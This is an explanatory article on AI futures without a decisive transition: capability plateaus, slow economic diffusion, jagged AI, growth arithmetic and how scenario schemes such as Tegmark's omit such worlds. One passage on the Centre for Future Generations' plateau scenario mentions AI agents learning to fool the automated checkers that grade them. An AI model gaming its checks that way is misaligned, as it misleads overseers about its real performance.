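# Long plateaus and slow diffusion: futures in which advanced AI brings no decisive transition

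## What is a world without a decisive AI transition?

A decisive AI transition is a change, within years or a few decades, in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do nearly all valuable work or takes control of the course of events. Most writers on the long-term future of AI assume that some such change is coming and ask who, or what, will control the result. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have also described futures without one. AI might stop improving, or it might improve a great deal but take most of a century to spread through firms, professions and households. In such futures, people keep doing much of the important work, and governments, companies and voters keep making the large decisions, possibly with the help of machines far more capable than today's.

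### Transformative AI, superintelligence and the decisive transition

The most demanding term in this debate is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a mind that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking they care about. Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes that definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and introduces a looser term, transformative AI. This is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Systems that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify, even if they were poor at most other things.

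Karnofsky also gives a more detailed test. AI passes if it can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also passes if, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, it can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Finally, it passes if a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main cause of the transition.

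Readers tend to underrate how large a decisive AI transition would be, because business writers use "fourth industrial revolution" for something much smaller. Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The shift that followed the first Industrial Revolution is far larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death and the two world wars.

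Other writers use "transformative" more broadly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort its uses into three levels, all of which involve practically irreversible change. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI shifts the long-run measures of human progress, a level that electricity alone would not have reached. Karnofsky's concept belongs at this third level.

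A decisive transition goes further, because it must be both fast and nearly complete. Britain's Industrial Revolution ran from about the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. If AI changed the world as much over as long a period, it would be transformative but would not bring a decisive transition. AI that could do the tasks behind 55% of the world's wages would pass one of Karnofsky's tests but leave the tasks behind the other 45% to people. A government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove might change history, but that government would still be in charge.

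Karnofsky notes that neither of the two definitions strictly implies the other, because one concerns AI's effect on the world and the other mostly its abilities. For many years, AI systems might be able to do half of all paid work while employers kept paying people to do it for legal or practical reasons.

A world without a decisive transition may contain a great deal of AI or rather little. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak (2023), names both cases. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls fairly soon, and people come to see AI much as they see nuclear power, whose early promise remains mostly unrealised. In "Futurama", AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one and does many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost, yet it remains a tool under human control. The online forum LessWrong defines AI-Fizzle as futures where transformative AI never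 appears. That definition excludes Futurama, which also lacks a decisive transition if people keep a substantial share of the work.

*The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this middle ground. It argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the future radically strange, because a general intelligence replaces human labour and judgement instead of just speeding up technology. The argument is strong if AI becomes general in that sense, but much weaker if AI excels at many things and still needs people for the rest. No definition can settle how long AI will stay like that.

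### Four routes

AI capabilities might plateau, levelling off for a long period well short of what is physically possible. Aaronson and Barak suggest this could happen if the data and computing power that AI needs rise so steeply with performance and reliability that humans remain more cost-effective for most jobs. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a plateau scenario in which training data run short and AI agents learn to fool the automated checkers that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. It placed the onset in 2026, and the year has nearly passed without a stall. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a scenario called "Slow Burn", in which AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. Governments could also hold capabilities down through a deliberate prohibition, but that would be a political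 decision rather than a technological or economic limit.

Alternatively, AI might keep improving and spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" also covers electricity and the internet. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them as separate stages, and they expect the economic effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan acknowledge in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years.

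Economists have a separate reason to expect modest growth, even if every firm had already adopted AI: total output is limited by weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. In Jones's account, growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

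Finally, AI might stay jagged, meaning superhuman on some tasks and poor on others that people find no harder. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 uses the word in this sense, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. A jagged AI need not have stalled, since its best scores may go on rising. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a 2025 essay written jointly by Narayanan, Kapoor and the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence. It says neither camp would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system can do well on average and still, at its worst, fail more badly than any human would, which rules it out wherever a single failure would do great damage.

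These routes would probably reinforce one another. Where AI is unreliable at one step of a process, a person stays at that step, which becomes a weak link. A firm with many weak links gains less from reorganising around AI, so adoption slows. Slow adoption may in turn hold back capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think the most capable systems will need a feedback loop with the real world as well as laboratory work.

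The evidence for each route is different, however. A run of record scores on AI tests is strong evidence against a stall but a poor guide to how fast hospitals change their procedures, and the UK government's scenarios treat adoption as a separate uncertainty. "Strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), the joint essay's term for systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, would weaken the case for nearly all the routes. When today's AI automates a task, the person who did it can usually move to another, but strong AGI would be better than people at making that move. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone built and deployed it within the next decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

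### Three claims that people run together

Someone who doubts that AI will soon upend the world may hold any of three views. The first is only that no sharp break will come in the next few decades. The second is that AI will transform the world thoroughly but gradually. The third is that AI, or technology in general, will permanently level off well short of what Bostrom calls technological maturity, which is productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

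If AI capabilities soon levelled off permanently, there would be no sharp break in the coming decades. But fifty years without a sharp break would not show that capabilities had levelled off permanently, because a slow transformation could be under way, or a sudden break could come in the fifty-first year.

This confusion affects Narayanan and Kapoor more than other writers. Their forecast covers the coming decades, and in the joint essay they expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but say they are "not claiming that AI progress—or human progress—will stop" there. "What comes after it? We do not know," they write. They compare themselves to observers at the dawn of the first Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial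 world but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity or computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) keep to this position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they reprint the passage and concede that parts of their framework may eventually need revision, at a date too distant to plan for. Their longer-term views lean towards slow transformation and don't support a permanent plateau. In the joint essay, they expect that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, and that people would still control AI systems and decide how to use them. They also allow for a gradual route to strong AGI, but place its endpoint beyond what anyone can reasonably foresee.

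The three claims also need very different evidence. Ten years of sluggish adoption would support the view that no break is near. To establish that a plateau is permanent, one would have to show that some obstacle will never be overcome, however long people try. Aaronson and Barak describe a possible future in which highly profitable AI always remains a couple of decades away, as nuclear fusion has seemed to, but they don't assign it a probability.

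### The arithmetic of growth

Economic growth rates put these claims on a common scale. An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, and at 30%, in about 2.6 years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 35 years | Size after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 2 times | 7 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.8 times | 19 times |
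| 10% | 7.3 years | 28 times | 14,000 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 9,700 times | about 250 billion times |

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) asks whether AI could raise that rate to 30%, which it calls explosive growth. Over the same period, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year, according to the full version of the report, published by Open Philanthropy. Jones finds that US growth has been stable at roughly 2% for 150 years.

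Steady growth of 2% a year multiplies output nearly twentyfold over 150 years. In the United States, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer all arrived during one such period and changed most of daily life, yet the growth rate stayed about the same. A future in which AI joins that list would have no sharp break, and after a century people would be some seven times richer than they are now. A plateau in technology as a whole would be different, because growth per person depends in the long run on new technology.

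Growth figures alone are not enough to determine whether a decisive transition has occurred. AI could take control of events before any boom appeared in the statistics. An advanced economy that grew by 10% a year for decades would be far outside historical experience, but its growth would not be explosive in Davidson's sense. Whether the transition had occurred in that economy would depend on how much of the work people still did and how many of the decisions they still made.

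As of December 2026, AI has not plateaued. The International AI Safety Report, published early in the year, left open whether progress up to 2030 would slow, continue or accelerate dramatically, according to the Australian government's summary page, *International AI safety report 2026*. The report cited a trend on which AI would complete software tasks of several hours by 2027. The best systems already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Kapoor and colleagues, who put more weight on bottlenecks than almost anyone, wrote in November that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected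 the agents' papers.

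## Why do most classifications of AI futures leave such worlds out?

One of the best-known lists of long-term AI futures includes none of the four routes. The physicist Max Tegmark described its twelve "aftermath" scenarios in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Sorting the scenarios by whether a superintelligence exists, and if not why not, makes the omission clear.

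### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Eight of the twelve scenarios contain a superintelligence. It may share the world with people under a system of property rights (Libertarian Utopia), run society by strict rules that most people welcome (Benevolent Dictator), or help so discreetly that many people doubt it exists (Protector God). In Enslaved God, people keep it confined and put it to work. In Zookeeper, it keeps some people around, and they feel like zoo animals. In Conquerors, it gets rid of humanity. In Descendants, it replaces humanity gently, and people come to regard the machines as worthy children.

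In the eighth, Gatekeeper, a single superintelligence exists to prevent anyone from building another, and otherwise interferes as little as it can. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, and technology never gets much further. Daily life might look much like life on a plateau, but the superintelligence would be maintaining that plateau.

That leaves four scenarios without superintelligence. In 1984, a human surveillance state bans the research. In Reversion, people give up modern technology and live in the style of the Amish. In Self-Destruction, humanity dies out before building a superintelligence, perhaps through nuclear war or engineered disease. In Egalitarian Utopia, people live peacefully beside cyborgs and "uploads" (human minds copied into computers), with no private property and a guaranteed income. According to Innovation Vista, a website that summarises the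 chapter, nobody builds a superintelligence in this last scenario because they lack incentives to do so. Even so, the scenario does not describe a technological plateau, since its society can copy minds into computers.

In the twelve scenarios, whenever superintelligence is absent, people have banned it, renounced it, lost interest in it or died. Where there is only one superintelligence, it blocks any others. No scenario has people trying for a century and failing because the problem is too hard, or building very capable AI and then finding that hospitals, courts and building sites change slowly.

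More recent work often has the same gap. The US think tank RAND published eight scenarios for AGI in 2025. In one of them, "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction, according to Geopolitic.ro (2025), which is again a political decision. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, begins by asking whether a superintelligent machine is possible and answers that nobody knows. Some researchers think humans will never build one, and the others' estimates run from a few decades to a couple of centuries. But Bess then considers only futures in which such a machine is possible, asking whether a global hegemon will emerge, whether it will be benevolent, and how people will relate to the machines if none emerges.

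### Schemes that have room for them

Aaronson and Barak modelled their five worlds on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five possible answers to the central unsolved problems of computational complexity and cryptography. They first ask whether AI fizzles. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation recognisably continues, and then whether the result is good or bad. If civilisation does continue, the result is either Futurama or "AI-Dystopia", where much the same technology leads to surveillance, mass job losses and the enrichment of a tiny elite. Otherwise it is either "Singularia", where AIs behave like benevolent gods, or "Paperclipalypse", where they wipe out humanity, possibly out of indifference.

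Three of the five worlds therefore have no machine that rules or replaces people. Aaronson and Barak leave the cause of a fizzle open. Many people would say that nuclear power fell short more for social and political reasons than technical ones, and Aaronson and Barak wonder whether the same could happen to AI. They describe their worlds as extreme cases and expect that reality may mix them or move from one to another. They also allow that the same future could be Futurama to some of its inhabitants and AI-Dystopia to others.

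The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) also allowed for disappointing progress. It introduced five scenarios for 2030 and described AGI as "not inevitable". The experts consulted for it gave estimates for the arrival of the first AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. It also listed four developments that could make the current approach falter: a shortage of computing power, a levelling-off in the gains from larger models, a lack of good training data, and slow adoption.

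One of the five scenarios, "AI Disappoints", combines several of these. In the full version (Government Office for Science, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, 2024), an "AI bust" in 2025 sets off a brief financial crisis, and investors move on to fusion and quantum computing. Many companies find that their data systems don't suit AI, and some stop mentioning the AI in their products. In reality, outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025, according to the UK government's update of June 2026.

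That update replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn", on the grounds that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, and AI spreads through the economy at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century. The pessimistic end of the range has moved up, and the lowest score on the update's capability scale now stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

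Something similar happened to the trajectories that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) drew up for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In their four cases, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best of 2025, although companies go on building products with it. They compare this case to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound.

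The OECD paper argues that progress could stall because larger models may stop bringing gains, training in reasoning may not carry over from mathematics and coding to other work, and new algorithms may fail to appear. It also gives reasons to doubt a stall, noting that better algorithms have kept appearing and that even disappointing gains would bring some improvement. It concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of its four cases. In the stall case, AI levels off at software tasks that take a human expert about four hours, succeeding more than half the time. The UK update cites a measurement of 12 hours at about the same success rate for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the paper's stall case describes.

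The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has gone furthest toward including such worlds. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article in the fund's magazine, gave policymakers three scenarios: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. Business as usual differs from the other two in assuming no upper limit to the complexity of the tasks a human brain can perform, so people can keep moving to harder work as machines take over the easier work, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. If there is a limit, machines may eventually reach it, and wages collapse. Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10%. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, repeats the three scenarios, each still above 10%, and describes business as usual as "akin to the internet boom".

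The IMF's own exercise, held in December 2025, no longer included business as usual in this sense. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 50 participants worked through two scenarios. Both assumed that by the early 2030s AI would be able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks. They differed only in how fast firms and societies adopted it, which let participants set aside technical feasibility. The baseline was the slower scenario, in which regulation, public resistance, poor infrastructure and a shortage of skills held adoption back. The IMF thus still takes slow diffusion seriously, but no longer considers a plateau in capability.

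| Scheme | How far ahead it looks | Room for a world without a decisive transition |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 10,000 years | Only through a ban, renunciation, lack of incentive, a gatekeeper or extinction |
| Aaronson and Barak | No fixed date | AI-Fizzle, Futurama |
| Government Office for Science | 2030 | AI Disappoints |
| UK government, 2026 update | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Slow Burn and other scenarios |
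| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | Progress Stalls, Progress Slows |
| Korinek | About 20 years | Business as usual |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | Five years | Slow diffusion only |

The official scenario sets cover only the next few years. A stall that lasted until 2030 would be four years old, which is very little evidence about whether AI could go a century without a decisive transition. Tegmark looks much further ahead but leaves out the stall. Aaronson and Barak come closest to combining a long horizon with a stall, since they describe a fizzle as a twenty-first century that fails to become the "century of AI". Bostrom also includes a plateau among his four families of long-term futures for humanity, but he is writing about technology in general.

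### Explanations for the omission

The simplest explanation is that such lists cover only what might happen once superintelligence has arrived, but this only partly fits Tegmark's list. His scenarios do come after a chapter on the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond human level, and the study guide SuperSummary places them after that event. However, in four of them (1984, Reversion, Egalitarian Utopia and Self-Destruction), superintelligence never comes, because people refuse it, do not want it or die first. Once Tegmark had included these, he had no logical reason to leave out worlds where it never comes for other reasons.

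Selection for high stakes explains that choice better, because a permanent police state would matter more than a disappointing technology. Some authors openly acknowledge selecting their scenarios. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios hard enough to test policies against. Wolf (2025) writes in *Advanced AI Futures* that the Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought. Aaronson and Barak remark that regulation is "not terribly important" if AI fizzles, which gives anyone writing for regulators a reason to leave out that scenario.

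Even so, high stakes cannot be the whole explanation, since AI Disappoints remained after a process designed to remove easy futures. It posed many problems for policymakers, including stagnant productivity and unsound decisions by inaccurate systems. It was also the favourite of the 32 members of the public who discussed the five scenarios in workshops. One of them found the other scenarios gloomier and liked that society and jobs still existed in this one.

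The question an author uses to sort futures probably matters more. Tegmark's scenarios differ largely in who controls the AI, or whom the AI controls. Where no superintelligence exists, much the same governments, companies and voters are in control as today, so this question doesn't help distinguish AI-Fizzle from Futurama. RAND's scenarios, at least those that Geopolitic.ro describes, focus on whether the United States or its rivals gain from AGI, which is the same kind of question at the level of countries.

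Classifications that sort futures by capability or speed almost automatically include a plateau. The OECD's four cases differ in speed, so one is necessarily the slowest. The UK's original team combined the two ends of five scales, including capability, which gave 32 combinations, half of them with weak AI. They discarded the implausible ones and asked experts to vote on a shortlist of 13. This sample of schemes is small, and Bess, who starts with feasibility and then drops it, fits the pattern only in part. But plateaus seem to be left out of debate too. An early commenter on Aaronson and Barak's essay observed that one camp in AI safety worries about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia and the other about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse, while neither thinks AI will fizzle.

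A more respectable reason for the gap in Tegmark's list is that the list classifies endpoints. It can reasonably leave out slow diffusion, which is a path that could end in any of the twelve scenarios. The chapter also covers "the next 10,000 years", and a delay of fifty or a hundred years is barely noticeable over such a span. Even one slow path can lead to different outcomes. The UK government's outlook for Slow Burn suggests that by 2040 AI might have left a modest economic legacy, like that of information technology in the 1990s, or that a new kind of AI might have caught institutions off guard after years of slow progress.

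A permanent plateau, however, is a final outcome. Excluding it requires assuming that anything physically possible and useful will eventually be built unless somebody prevents it or everybody dies. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about technology that needs its own evidence.

Gradual change also makes a poor story. It is hard to show that this influenced anyone, but the UK scenarios suggest it may have. AI Disappoints includes a financial crisis and Slow Burn a market correction in 2028, perhaps to add drama to otherwise uneventful futures, though the crashes also have an economic role, since a fall in investment would slow research. Some authors doubt that a quiet future is possible at all. The Centre for Future Generations includes a plateau but insists that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because wide adoption of the AI that already exists could change work and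 culture.

### When the omission matters

Someone writing about what to do if superintelligence arrives can reasonably list only the futures in which it does. Those futures may deserve most of the attention because they are more dangerous, even if they are less likely.

The defence fails once readers take the list as complete, which they easily do when others repeat it without the condition. Conn presents Tegmark's twelve as possible scenarios for "humanity's future, depending on how AI is created and evolves", below a headline question about whether humans and AI will live together peacefully or AI will take over. A newcomer who starts from that page has little reason to suspect that AI might do neither.

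It also fails when people attach probabilities to the scenarios. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 30% chance that, if it does, the outcome resembles Conquerors. The overall chance of Conquerors is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If the same person divides 100% among scenarios that all assume arrival, Conquerors gets 30%, because none of the scenarios covers the 40% chance of no arrival.

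Tegmark's list would distort the numbers in a different way, since it mixes worlds with and without superintelligence. The missing 40% could go to 1984 (a surveillance state), Reversion (a retreat from technology), Egalitarian Utopia (the abolition of property) and Self-Destruction (human extinction). This would misrepresent a person who only expected the engineering to be difficult.

Several authors avoid the problem. Korinek gives only minimum probabilities for three scenarios, which leaves up to 70% to be divided among them or assigned to something else. The UK and OECD scenarios have no probabilities attached, and neither do Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. Forecasters have since assigned probabilities to the five worlds, treating the list as exhaustive even though Aaronson and Barak said it was not.

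Such errors could affect policy, because the worlds call for very different measures. For Futurama, Aaronson and Barak would treat AI somewhat like medicines, with trials before mass use, and add antitrust rules to keep power from concentrating. For Paperclipalypse, they think perhaps only a worldwide halt, enforced by military means, would help. A government that ignored the milder worlds would judge every policy by how well it handled the extreme ones.

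## How slowly does AI spread through the economy?

Slow diffusion is the most fully argued of the milder futures. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to economy into four stages and ask what slows each one.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Invention, in their terms, is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations restructure around it. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms start using the tool in large numbers.

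Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give a measure for each stage and a limit on its speed. They divide the last part of the process into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation by institutions.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test a product with professionals | Gap between capability and reliability |
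| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change, laws and norms |

The limit on invention matters least to the argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold however fast methods improved. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but they doubt that more papers mean proportionately more progress. They cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. AI researchers themselves sidelined neural networks for decades.

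Innovation is slower where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. That took over two decades because safety limited how much further each round could go than the last. In offices, much of what an AI would need to learn is unwritten, so each sector, and sometimes each company, has to go through its own loop. Privacy rules limit how much these sectors and companies can share.

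Test scores are a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recall. The legal tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a court filing, are the hardest to test because they have no single right answer.

Adoption depends on how fast people change their habits. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The same study estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies an assumption that AI made each hour of use about 25% more productive. With so few hours involved, even a much larger gain per hour would have had a modest effect.

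Full diffusion also requires organisations, and sometimes legislatures, to act together. In their September 2025 restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though better technology exists and everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

Innovation and diffusion also drive each other, because developers learn from how people use AI. As automation makes some tasks cheap, people move to others, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect will largely involve supervising AI. They therefore don't expect a single moment when a large part of the economy becomes automatable.

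### How the position has changed

The September 2025 restatement made the thesis more general and harder to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed a surge of interest in it after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and they told the new sympathisers that they had misunderstood it. The thesis predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should count as evidence for or against it. Many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, and an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

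They also called the thesis "almost tautological" and a very weak claim. That describes the causal chain, since few people would deny that someone has to build, buy and learn to use a technology before it changes the economy. But one can accept every link in the chain and expect each to take two years instead of fifteen, so the forecast is a stronger claim that only evidence about speed can settle.

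The emphasis had shifted again by 10 November 2026, when Kapoor and colleagues announced a non-profit research group called STABL (the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab). They place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. The other treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they want to speed some of it up. For example, they ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing in clinical trials, which take years. They also regard resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, as an obstacle to progress.

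Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their view of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they said they hardly discussed it because outside bottlenecks would remain, and they thought the field was nowhere close to it. In 2026 measuring progress towards it became one of STABL's four lines of research. They still forecast slow social change, but they now base that forecast more on institutions and less on doubts about the technology.

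### What history says about speed

The electric motor is the favourite precedent for slow diffusion. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery within about two years. Yet in 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes both 1900 figures from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, who used them to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Devine (1983) found that steam engines provided around 80% of mechanical drive at the turn of the century and that electricity had overtaken them by 1920.

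The cause of the delay is directly relevant to AI. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine turning a shaft that ran the length of the building, and every machine had to connect to that shaft. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with an electric motor. They gained much more when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also gave workers more autonomy and changed whom firms hired and how they trained them. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright date the resulting acceleration in US manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, roughly four decades after Edison's first stations.

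A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but changes nothing else is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else the same. But electrification also required new power stations, cables and motors, whereas AI reaches most offices over their existing connections. Electrification is therefore good evidence that reorganisation takes time, but weaker evidence that it must take forty years.

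Broader data show a similar average, with wide variation. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from transport and steel to electricity and computing. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A 2008 version of the paper reported an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39 years. In that version, differences between technologies explained 54% of the variance, and differences between countries explained only 18%. Newer technologies spread faster, a trend that began long before the digital era.

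Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, but it falls from 50 years for the period before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Some of that fall may occur only because the newer technologies are so recent, since one invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of 50 years.

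The 45-year figure is the average time a technology takes to arrive in a country, across rich and poor countries. It doesn't measure how long a technology takes to become common, though people often quote it as a forecast of how long AI will take to transform a rich economy. Chatbots arrived almost everywhere within a few years. Intensity, or how much a country uses a technology once it has it, is more relevant. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although the newest technologies show signs of convergence.

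### Why the early years look disappointing

Even where reorganisation is under way, official statistics may miss it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the standard accounting of growth, which splits the growth of output into three parts:

growth of output = capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + productivity growth

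Statisticians measure productivity growth as the growth in output that growth in measured inputs doesn't explain. Suppose a firm that makes 100 units a year assigns 5% of its staff and equipment to redesigning its processes around a new technology. It now makes 95 units with the same measured inputs, so its productivity appears to have fallen by 5%. The firm has also produced new procedures and retrained staff, but these valuable assets seldom appear on a balance sheet. When they raise output some years later, the statistics overstate productivity growth because they don't count the assets as inputs. The error therefore dips and then rises over time, tracing a J-shaped curve.

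Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of the hidden assets by comparing the stock market value of firms with the assets on their books. They estimate that true US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, largely because of software. Official figures therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. AI's effect was still small but growing. The method is less reliable in a boom, because share prices also rise when investors expect monopoly profits or are too optimistic.

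The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from weak productivity that AI has failed, but it isn't evidence that AI is succeeding. A technology that never pays off would also begin with costs and no visible gains, so the two cases can be told apart only by whether productivity later rises.

### The arithmetic of a slow spread

Suppose a technology will eventually raise output by 50%. If it takes *T* years to spread, it adds 1.5^(1/*T*) − 1 to growth each year, which is 4.1% over 10 years and 1.0% over 40. An economy already growing at 2% would grow at about 6% if the technology spread in 10 years, which would be hard to miss, and at 3% if it took 40, which is within ordinary experience. After ten years, the faster economy would have the full 50% gain and the slower one 11%.

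Real technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve rather than at a constant rate, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The economist Zvi Griliches showed this in 1957 for hybrid corn in the American Midwest. The next table applies a logistic curve, which has this shape, to the same technology. Adoption takes 10 years to go from 10% to 90% in the fast case and 40 years in the slow case.

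| Share of eventual adoption reached | Added to annual growth, fast case | Added to annual growth, slow case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Getting from 1% to 10% takes about five and a half years on the fast curve and 22 on the slow one, but the curves are so close for the first few years that nobody could tell them apart using national statistics. Generative AI has been on the mass market for about four years.

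### Adoption and output in 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau business survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The figure counts every business equally, regardless of size, and does not distinguish firms that have rebuilt their operations around AI from those that merely have someone who drafts letters with a chatbot.

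Gallup asks employees instead. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), it reported that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily, so most users used it less than daily. The answers depend on what people remember and what they recognise as AI, and they can't be compared with the 2024 estimate because they don't give a number of hours.

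In McKinsey's survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. That share includes companies with trivial savings as well as those with large ones. AI can also bring real benefits that don't show up in profit, because a firm may pass its savings on to customers or still be paying for the reorganisation that the J-curve describes.

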